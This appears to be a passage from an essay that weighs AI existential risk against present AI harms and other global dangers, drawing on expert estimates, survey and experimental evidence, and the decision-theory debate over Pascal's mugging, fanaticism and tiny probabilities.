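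Some of the rankings also depended on how far off their authors thought advanced AI was. Kruel asked for a milestone that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. Levesque named reading comprehension at the level of a ten-year-old. Cohen thought that a machine able to read and understand would far outdo people within days, weeks or months, but he called such a machine "still well beyond our grasp". Language models have since passed Levesque's milestone. Neither man would necessarily rank AI first now, but both rankings need to be reconsidered.

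### One chance in ten thousand

Nilsson, one of Kruel's correspondents, ranked AI low as a risk but still wanted work on its safety to begin at once. He thought this work should go on alongside AI research, with slightly more money than was then being spent and vastly more as human-level AI came closer. He also thought awareness of the risk was too low.

Nilsson's estimate of a 0.01 per cent chance of human extinction supports both halves of that view. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would save 80,000 lives in expectation. If it cost $320 million, it would be as cost-effective as bed nets, at $4,000 a life, so even a risk this small can merit a good deal of attention.

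It would not be enough to put AI first if other risks are larger. Global warming would outrank AI by expected deaths if it killed more than 8,000 people a year for a century. Nilsson's claim about nuclear terrorism needs more support. A single bomb that was certain to go off and kill half a million people would cause fewer expected deaths than his 0.01 per cent implies for AI. To put terrorism first, he would have to expect several such bombs, or a war to follow one of them. He may have meant only that an attack was more likely.

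One reader noticed that Nilsson's other answers seemed hard to reconcile with the 0.01 per cent. He gave a 90 per cent chance that machines would be able to do about 80 per cent of human jobs by 2100, and a 90 per cent chance that such a machine would improve itself to a vastly superhuman level within five years. Multiplying these gives about an 81 per cent chance of superhuman AI by 2105. If nearly all of that probability falls within this century, the 0.01 per cent implies that such a machine would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of causing extinction.

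The numbers can be reconciled. Nilsson measured superhuman intelligence by performance at jobs, and a machine could be excellent at every job without being able to overpower anyone. He may also have trusted its makers. But he did not explain why such a machine was so unlikely to cause extinction, and the result depends on that probability. If it were 1 per cent instead of 1 in 8,000, the expected deaths would rise from 800,000 to about 65 million.

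Longtermists could accept Nilsson's probability and still reject his ranking. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10^14 future people, a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives. If civilisation recovered from a terrorist attack, the loss would be limited to the people the attack killed. Some of Kruel's readers complained that his correspondents confused terrible events with extinction, but Hayes distinguished the two in his answer. He was most concerned about global warming, which he thought might destroy the present global civilisation but would not wipe out humanity. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations can reasonably put global warming first.

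### Why a known mechanism might matter

When people know how a disaster would happen, they can see where to interrupt it. They can guard enriched uranium or cut emissions, then check that the uranium is still there or that emissions have fallen. In 2012 nobody could take similar steps against civilisation-changing AI, because it did not exist.

Estimates of a poorly understood danger are also easy to push around. The AI researcher Abram Demski gave Kruel five conditions that would together make extinction likely, among them that the machine formed its own long-term goals and had no equally capable rivals. He assigned each a rough probability and multiplied:

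0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00045

Demski then roughly doubled the result to 0.001, to allow for scenarios he had left out. He acknowledged that this method was weak, because he had listed factors that might reduce the risk and each one made the number smaller. He wondered whether he had found so many because he was looking for them. Someone who listed different ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, and added up their probabilities, could as easily push the number up.

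This is a good reason to distrust precise figures for AI risk, including low ones, but a weaker reason to rank AI below other dangers. Knowing how a danger works makes it easier to estimate and reduce, but doesn't make it larger. Always favouring dangers with known mechanisms would also put every new danger last until somebody had seen it happen, which is too late for an existential catastrophe.

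AI itself also poses both known and speculative dangers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish machines that pursue their own goals from people who use AI to build weapons. They cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers easily repurposed a system for designing medicines to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known agent. Anyone who, like Uther, worries more about biology than about AI now has to consider what AI adds to the danger from biology.

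### Harms already happening

The open letter that Russell signed, calling for a pause in AI development, appeared in March 2023. It cited a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots". Three days later four of that paper's authors objected. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms that AI systems were already causing. They named three:

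- Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few firms.
- Synthetic text and images are spreading quickly, reproducing old forms of oppression and polluting the information that people rely on.
- Power is collecting in a few hands, which makes social inequality worse.

In their statement, Gebru and colleagues called longtermism a dangerous ideology that "ignores the actual harms" of AI. They also objected to talk of powerful digital minds, arguing that it shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. They want builders to answer for any damage their systems do.

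Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute gave more examples in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. These include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. Contractors who label violent or abusive material so that chatbots will not produce it often find the work traumatic.

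This argument is more about obligation than expected value. A company that underpays its contractors owes them better treatment, whatever else threatens the world, just as a driver who injures someone still owes damages even though malaria kills more people. The victims also have little influence over the technology. Gebru and colleagues thought neither technology executives nor academics should make the decisions alone, and wanted immigrants, artists and gig workers to have a say. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on AI and the global South, extends the complaint to whole countries. It describes the extinction framing as one that wealthy groups in the global North favour, and points to the misinformation that Kenya suffered before large language models existed.

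The argument from justice is strong when applied to what companies and regulators owe to particular people, but a foundation can't use it to choose which cause to fund. How much a harm matters also depends on more than its certainty. A certain harm to a thousand people has the same expected value as a one in a thousand chance of the same harm to a million, though many people think the known victims have the stronger claim.

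Bender and Hanna also argued that language models understand nothing and cannot reason, so the fear that they might become dangerous rests on junk science. That argument has become much less convincing now that AI systems solve problems that had defeated specialists. But the rest of their case does not depend on it, because a program that wrongly rejects a rental applicant does the same harm whether or not a later program could take over the world.

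Many AI researchers also worry mostly about nearer harms. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026) surveyed 4,260 of them in summer 2024 and asked what one thing about AI worried them most. Existential risk came up in only 3.4 per cent of answers, compared with 10.6 per cent for malicious use, 8.8 per cent for misinformation and 7.1 per cent for jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks.

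The survey is a weaker corrective than it looks, because the answers were sorted into about fifty categories and almost every share is therefore small. Bias drew 4.5 per cent and the concentration of power 3.9 per cent, hardly more than existential risk. Alignment and control, a separate category, drew 4.0 per cent, and advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment together drew another 4.6 per cent. Some answers fell into more than one category, but fears related to takeover may well have been about as common as fears of malicious use. Only about 5 per cent of the people contacted completed the survey, which is now more than two years old. A person's greatest worry is also a poor guide to what else they think deserves attention.

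### Whether talk of extinction distracts

Critics often go further and claim that concern about extinction distracts from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Others include harms unrelated to AI. In RMIT's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, the cyber security researcher Matthew Warren dismissed a 2023 warning about extinction as hype that distracts from global warming, pollution and famine. If these critics are right, even modest attention to AI takeover leaves less for present harms, and its supporters have not taken this into account.

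Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

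Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how great their impact would be. The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If extinction talk distracts people, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. They had these effects:

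| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
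| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because, when many hypotheses are tested, some will look true by chance. The only clear effect in the table is an increase in concern. The one sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which just missed the usual threshold. It did not recur in the third study, which was larger but had each person rate every statement instead of one.

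The experiments show that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs soon afterwards. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is too strong. People in these experiments could rate every danger a ten, but a legislature has limited hours and a foundation has a limited budget, so either may have to take from one cause to give to another. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

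We also can't learn much from the ratings about how people would set priorities. Respondents scored the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones on the ten-point scale. Few of them can have believed that human extinction would be no worse than a wave of job losses. The scores were probably close because a ten-point scale is too short to show a difference as large as the one Parfit had in mind.

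The best evidence on whether talk of extinction diverts lawmakers from present harms comes from Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter. They point out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. So talk of extinction had not pushed present harms off the agenda. But nobody knows how many more bills on present harms might have passed if legislators had not spent time on the one he vetoed. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible, but doubt that it is significant.

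Money is harder still to trace. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis which found that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding as concern about extinction grew. That is evidence against a collapse in their funding, but we can't tell from it how much they would have received if that concern hadn't grown. It also isn't obvious that money spent on preventing AI takeover would otherwise have gone to workers' rights or fair housing, since a longtermist donor who gave up on AI might well fund work on pandemics instead.

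Critics also suspect the motives of companies that warn about their own products. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that the companies were saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this would be a risky strategy, because frightened voters tend to want more regulation. The tobacco and energy industries, by contrast, usually played down the dangers of what they sold. Still, a company might welcome rules that apply only to future systems while resisting rules on the data it takes today. Its motives are a good reason not to let it write the rules, though they don't affect whether the danger is real.

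### Rules that serve both

Present harms and takeover compete less for priority when one measure reduces both. Gebru and colleagues asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and holding builders responsible for what their systems produce. Someone worried about takeover has reason to want the same laws, since outsiders can't check a system they know nothing about, and a company that pays for small accidents has more incentive to prevent large ones. Gebru and colleagues also agreed with some of the open letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic images.

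Each side may also need the other's supporters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaigner who cares only about AI takeover might therefore win more support by starting with present harms.

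Some critics conclude that preventing an AI takeover needs no separate effort. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, these critics hold that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed and malice. The critics add that we already have good reasons to restrain those failings, and that doing so would also deal with the danger of takeover. Swoboda and colleagues find this too hasty, because nobody will know which failings matter most unless somebody studies how a takeover might happen. They also note, as Bostrom did, that humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligent machine.

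The overlap has limits in practice. Removing slurs and stereotypes from training data probably does little to prevent a takeover, and research on controlling superhuman machines does not help someone the police have wrongly arrested. On some questions the two concerns conflict. Most of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed wanted advanced models to be open source, and many thought industry had too much influence over research. Publishing a model reduces the power of a few large companies, but if it later proves dangerous, nobody can recall the copies.

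## Whether very small probabilities should decide what we do

Even for someone who ranks everything by expected value, preventing an AI takeover comes first only if spending on it lowers the probability by enough. Some people hold that any nonzero probability of a takeover is sufficient because the stakes are so large, but taken literally this is false. With 10^16 future lives at stake, Bostrom's most conservative figure, $100 spent on AI must lower the probability of catastrophe by 2.5 × 10^-18 to do as much good as $100 spent on bed nets. If it lowered the probability by only a tenth of that, the nets would do more good.

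For any finite stake, some probability is too low to be worth acting on. Every nonzero probability would justify acting only if the stakes were infinite, or if someone could keep raising them as the probability fell, as in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger does this by promising larger and larger rewards.

### Two muggings

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if he doesn't get it, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 3 to the power of 3, or 27, and each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. So 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. The fourth arrow makes the number too large to picture.

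A bigger threat is harder to believe, but its size can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky accounted for the lower probability with a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. Under this rule, the probability of a hypothesis is roughly 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it, so every extra bit halves the probability. But a program needs very few extra bits to turn a large number into a vastly larger one, such as 3↑↑↑3 into 3↑↑↑↑3. Even if the probability had as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would leave a number practically as large as 3↑↑↑↑3 itself.

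Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay the stranger, and he would sooner have doubted his own grasp of rationality than done so. He worried that a computer built to maximise expected value would lack the instinct to dismiss the stranger, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory answer.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with a promise instead of a threat, and with numbers small enough to follow. A mugger who has forgotten his gun meets Blaise Pascal, whose wallet holds ten livres, worth one happy day to him. Pascal values happy days in proportion to their number, without limit, and he is indifferent to risk and doesn't discount the future. He thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the mugger will keep his word. When the mugger offers to repay 2,000 times the money, Pascal at first has a good defence, which is that he would trust him much less to repay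 so large a sum.

So the mugger claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension. He asks how likely it is that he has such powers and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Only then does the mugger make his offer:

- **10 quadrillion happy days:** 10^16 × 10^-16 = 1 expected day, exactly what the wallet is worth.
- **1,000 quadrillion happy days:** 10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 expected days, for the price of one.

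Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. His mistake may have been to accept the same probability for every promise. If he had lowered the probability in proportion to the size of the offer, as he did when the offer was money, no offer would have tempted him. But he would then need a reason to think that a magician who promises 10^18 days is a hundred times less credible than one who promises 10^16, and likewise for every larger promise. Yudkowsky's point about short programs suggests that no such reason exists.

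### What Matthews heard at the conference

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. He was surprised by how much of the talk was about AI. When he raised doubts, he often heard that even a very small chance of reducing the risk from AI would do more good than fighting poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) quotes his reply that this logic could defend almost anything. If a wizard said that humanity would die out unless you gave him $10 for a spell, you would have to pay him even if you put the chance that he was right at one in 10^19.

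Matthews also complained that the probabilities were made up. A gift of $1,000 to Yudkowsky's institute might lower the risk by 10^-17, which would save an expected 10^35 lives, or by something like 10^-66, which would save far less than one. He didn't believe anyone could tell which.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that nobody should ever use a probability like 10^-66. To show how small it is, he imagined an AI researcher about to switch on a dangerous machine. In that second a tornado carries the researcher off, a meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. He then learns from a newspaper that Trump and Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that he has won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander roughly estimated the probability of all this at 10^-65, so Matthews was suggesting that a donation to safety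 research might be even less likely to work than that.

The joke makes the serious point that anyone who gives something a probability of 10^-66 is claiming to know an enormous amount about it. But ruling out absurdly low probabilities doesn't show that the real one is high enough to favour the gift over bed nets. If 10^52 lives are at stake, even a cut in risk of 10^-50 would make the gift better. If only 10^16 are, a cut of 10^-17 saves 0.1 lives per $1,000, fewer than the 0.25 that bed nets save. The ranking therefore depends on a guess about how many people might one day live around other stars or inside computers.

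In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Ryan Carey objected instead that Yudkowsky's institute had disowned this kind of reasoning years before, and that Matthews had given no grounds for thinking the odds so small. Matthews doubted whether human-level AI was possible and whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people. Carey thought such doubts should put the probability nearer to a half than to 10^-15. Wiblin and Yudkowsky had also denied that the odds were tiny. But another conference attendee commented below Carey's article that Matthews was only reporting what people told him, and that he had heard much the same himself. So the charge was fair to some of the people Matthews met, but it did not apply to anyone who thought the danger was large and the research promising.

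Eleven years later Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong to dismiss AI. He had assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists and insurers would already be responding to it. But his retraction is only about AI, and it gives no new reason to accept the wizard's offer. Events since 2015 suggest that the odds of danger from AI were never tiny, but they don't show that people should act on tiny odds.

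### The chance of disaster and the chance of preventing it

When critics call AI safety a Pascal's mugging, its defenders usually answer that many experts put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this is the wrong probability, and that what matters is the chance that our efforts would prevent the catastrophe. In his example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet, and you think he is almost certainly lying. He protests that this can't be a Pascal's mugging because the chance of hell is 50 per cent, but the chance that giving him your wallet would prevent it is tiny.

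Nobody would be persuaded, because he has given you no reason to think that paying him would change the probability at all. The same test applies to a career or a donation. A given person, grant or policy has to change the probability of catastrophe by a reasonable amount.

Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction this century, and an afternoon spent writing a blog post would lower that chance by one in 10^15. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the post would save 0.000008 lives in expectation. Adding 10^16 future lives brings the total to about ten. The case for writing the post then depends entirely on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast number, as it did in the alley, even though the chance of extinction is 20 per cent.

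By contrast, Nilsson put the risk of extinction at only 1 in 10,000. Even so, a $320 million programme that cut that risk by a tenth would save present lives as cheaply as bed nets do, so it could be justified without considering the far future.

Thornley thinks that one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to take seriously. A few politicians and company heads will make the important decisions, and he reckons his readers are at most about four introductions away from them. This argument is rather loose, because most people are a few introductions away from almost anybody, and we can't infer from the length of the chain how often the person at the end of it changes his mind.

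The level of risk still matters because it limits how much anyone can reduce it. Nobody can take a percentage point off a risk of one in a billion, but a determined government might well take one off a risk of 20 per cent. Pointing to the level of risk is therefore a reasonable reply to people who ask whether society as a whole should bother, but it is not enough for someone deciding whether to change careers, who also needs to know how much one more researcher would add. If 10,000 researchers would together lower the risk by one percentage point, each would lower it by an average of one in a million.

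### One in a million

People also act on odds of that order outside airline safety. Engineers inspect buildings although only about one in a million collapses each year, and householders are glad that they do. Carey quotes an estimate by Wiblin that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result. Critics may call such volunteers naive, but they don't accuse them of falling for Pascal's mugging. Astronomers search at public expense for asteroids large enough to wipe us out, even though the chance that one will hit the Earth this century may be lower than one in a million.

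Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike by counting asteroids and craters, and pollsters can learn from past elections, but estimates for AI have no such record behind them. A donor who puts the chance of averting an AI takeover at one in a million could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. That is a good reason to lower the estimate, since if someone ranks a hundred projects by guesswork, those at the top will be there partly because the guesses about them were too generous. But it doesn't justify ignoring the estimate, because a project given a one-in-a-thousand chance of success could still be worth funding after a very large correction.

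Ordinary prudence gives no guidance about 10^-17, however, a probability that nobody meets in the course of buying insurance.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

If people should act on a chance of one in a million but not on a chance of 10^-17, there should be a sensible threshold in between. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to find. In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999 squared, or about 0.998. Each trade multiplies the years by ten for a slight extra risk, so you keep accepting. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working,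 and you die that night.

Every trade seemed to improve on the one before, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. The general argument needs no devil:

1. Start with a payoff that is certain, however good it is.
2. Suppose that a large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for a slight fall in its probability.
3. Then a finite number of slight falls, each with a large enough increase, leads from certainty to any probability above zero, however tiny.
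4. Suppose also that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
5. It follows that a tiny enough chance of a great enough good is better than the payoff that was certain.

The conclusion is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas define slightly differently and call recklessness. Anyone who wants to avoid it must reject step 2 or step 4. Beckstead and Thomas call rejecting step 2 timidity, because it means refusing at least one of the devil's trades however much he offers. Some philosophers reject step 4, but this leaves them without a consistent ranking of options, and Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to follow them. Most of the debate has been about timidity, which takes two main forms.

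### Rounding down to zero

The older approach is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a 1714 letter, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived it in 2019 under the name Nicolausian discounting. If the threshold is, say, one in a trillion, Pascal keeps his wallet, because he thinks the chance that the mugger is telling the truth is far smaller.

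The simplest rule, which is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, fails because an outcome's probability depends on how specifically it is described. A 50% chance of ten more years of happy life is plainly worth having. But those years could unfold in so many slightly different ways that each has a probability below the threshold, and someone who ignored them all would think the offer worthless. Beckstead and Thomas revise the rule so that it excludes only the unlikely extremes, the very best and very worst results, and uses those only to break ties. Pruss (2022) proposes a similar revision.

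The repaired rule still has a sharp threshold. A chance of creating 10^80 good lives that falls just below it ranks no higher than a chance of creating a single life that falls just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a per cent. Long shots above the threshold can also still decide what we do. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a probability of 1.1 in 100,000 counts in full, and a large enough prize at those odds will outrank any certain good.

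Small risks also add up. Suppose that crossing a road without looking carries an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Someone who ignores risks below 10 in a million could ignore this one every time. Over 80 years of crossing once a day, the chance of injury would be about one in five. Pruss proposes applying the rule to whole policies instead of single choices, so that never looking counts as one decision with a large risk. This seems right, but the answer then depends on which choices one groups together.

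For AI, the grouping is across people as well as over time. Together, the 10,000 researchers would cut the risk by one percentage point, which averages one in a million each. If they all round that down to zero, nobody does the work, and 80 million lives are lost in expectation.

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that longtermism can still be right if we ignore probabilities below some threshold, even though it seems to depend on small chances of huge futures. A critic could try applying the threshold to the chance of catastrophe, the chance of an enormous future, or the difference that one person makes. The chance of catastrophe is too large to ignore, since Greaves and MacAskill needed only 0.1 per cent. Ignoring the chance that people will settle space or live as software removes most of the future lives, but AI safety still did 4,000 times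 as much good as bed nets on the restricted estimate, which leaves both out.

The case for ignoring very small probabilities is strongest when applied to the difference a single donation makes. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, giving $100 lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion, which many people would be happy to ignore. But if that gift is part of a billion dollars from many donors, the total lowers the probability by 1 in 100,000. Whether a threshold for ignoring small probabilities defeats the argument for prioritising AI therefore depends on whether donors consider their own gift alone or as a share of what they all give. People who vote or refuse to drop litter usually think of their action as part of what many people do.

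### A ceiling on value

The other approach leaves the probabilities alone and limits the value. Suppose that no future, however large, could be worth more than a trillion lives. Beyond a certain point, the mugger can no longer improve his offer by promising more. A programme that cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 could still be worth up to ten million lives, while a cut of 10^-17 could be worth at most 0.00001 of a life. This result would appeal to someone who wants to keep the ordinary case for AI safety and reject the extravagant one.

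Putting a ceiling on value has a drawback, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a coin toss. One option gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra years add almost nothing, and one should give them all up to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery. Since heads and tails are equally likely, our poor grasp of tiny probabilities can't explain the problem.

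A ceiling on value can itself lead us to favour long shots. In another of their examples, historians in a utopia are nearly certain that the past was as good as the present, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, and a modest benefit to everyone alive would count for almost nothing. A project that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, could then be judged better.

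Resisting a mugger who threatens harm instead of promising benefits requires a floor on value as well as a ceiling, so that beyond some point extra suffering hardly counts. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to believe, because another year of torment doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a great deal of it. Anyone who fears that an AI takeover could lead to suffering on a huge scale has a particular reason to dislike a floor, since the suffering of most victims would hardly count.

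### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Few philosophers have argued for fanaticism directly. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, begins with a case that makes the view look as bad as possible. You have $2,000 to give away. If you spend it on bed nets, you will certainly save one life. You could instead fund research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, this research might allow infinitely many blissful lives. The chance that your donation makes the difference might be 1 in 10^100. Expected value favours the research, and would even if the nets saved a billion people.

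Wilkinson admits that this is counterintuitive, but he doesn't trust the intuition. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when a fingerprint match had a one in a hundred chance of being false as when the chance was one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no such risk. People who treat chances of one in a hundred and one in a million alike are poor judges of a probability as small as 10^-100. This weakens the case against fanaticism, but it is hardly a reason to accept fanaticism.

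His positive arguments do not assume that people should maximise expected value. He starts with a chain of trades like the devil's. According to a summary of Wilkinson's paper, if we refuse to follow the chain to its end, there must be two probabilities along it, as close together as we like, where no value at the lower probability, however vast, is better than any value at the higher one, however small. This is the same cliff that Monton's rule creates, and Wilkinson argues that we must either accept one or rank gambles of the same structure inconsistently.

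Then he adapts an objection of Parfit's about ancient Egypt. If we reject fanaticism, our choice between two charities can depend on how many people lived happily under the pharaohs, although neither charity can affect them. Beckstead and Thomas give a precise version. Suppose that a distant galaxy, which nobody here can influence, has a probability p of containing n good lives. Two projects are possible on Earth:

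- **The small project** creates n lives with probability q, and works only if the galaxy is empty.
- **The large project** creates N lives with probability p, and works only if the galaxy is inhabited.

The large project offers a trillion times as many lives as the small one (N rather than n), with a trillion times the probability (p rather than q). If we also count the lives in the galaxy, the small project gives a universe with n lives with probability p + q. The large one gives a universe with n + N lives with probability p, which is very slightly lower. But a timid theory implies that, for some n and p, no increase in the payoff can make up for such a slight fall in probability. Someone who holds the theory must then deny that the large project is better, because of lives that neither project affects.

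Wilkinson's last argument, which he calls the Indology Objection, concerns what we might learn about such distant lives. In some cases, a person who rejects fanaticism will not rank the long shot higher now, although he knows he would do so once he learned the facts, whatever they were. His ranking would then depend on doing research whose findings could make no difference to it. Other philosophers have attacked the premises of the Egyptian argument, and Wilkinson defends them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

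These are strong arguments, and I know of no timid theory that escapes all of them without some cost.

Fanaticism has problems too. Suppose a gamble gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the gamble is worth more than any prize it can give. Whatever the winner receives, he would rather exchange it for another play. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory values some gambles above all their possible prizes, unless it gives up the even more basic principle that an option which turns out at least as well whatever happens is at least as good.

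They also show that a fanatic will, on very weak assumptions, prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. If a bare nonzero probability were enough to give a cause priority, the money would go to positronium, or to whichever religion seemed most likely to provide eternal life, rather than to AI safety, where the usual estimates of the stakes are finite. Fanaticism is therefore a poor basis for giving AI priority.

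One can also decline to choose. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the devil's trades by treating decision theory as a tool that people may set aside when it gives bad results. Most of us would respond to the mugger in the same way. This leaves open how large a value must be before decision theory fails, and longtermists and their critics would disagree about whether 10^16 lives is large enough.

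### Which way a small chance points

The stranger in the alley might be lying, and might kill his simulated people only if you pay. Critics of Pascal's original wager, that one should believe in God for the sake of an infinite reward, have long made the same point with rival gods, and Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. When one of his readers said that the possibilities should cancel out, another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A fanatic would then still pay, because he multiplies even a slight difference in probability by 3↑↑↑↑3.

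The value of an action depends on the chance that it prevents a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one. Suppose a grant has a 3 in a million chance of preventing extinction and a 2 in a million chance of causing it. With 10^16 lives at stake, the grant saves ten billion lives in expectation. If the chance of harm is really 4 in a million, it loses ten billion lives in expectation. Larger stakes make this mistake worse without making it easier to find out which figure is correct.

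This also makes Alexander's reply to Matthews incomplete. It may be absurd to give any single event a probability of 10^-66, but the difference between two probabilities can be that small, or negative, without anyone being overconfident about either.

Stories that support opposite decisions are easy to invent. The programmer Bram Cohen compares warnings of AI doom to the story of an alien who asks for $20 to repair his spaceship and promises utopia in return. He objects that equally plausible speculation supports the opposite advice, for example that AI might bring utopia and we should hurry, or that safety-minded AI research might put off disaster for centuries. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the realistic but tiny chance that an everyday act will alter humanity's future, though refusing him also has a tiny chance of altering it.

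For AI, the worry about direction is a practical one. Matthews suggested in 2015 that safety research might be self-defeating, since much of it was AI research and could bring the danger closer. Carey replied that people could also work on forecasting, persuade politicians, or develop safety methods faster than raw capability, and that it would be odd if all of these made things worse. He was right that they need not all backfire, but a donor has to choose a particular one, and that one still might.

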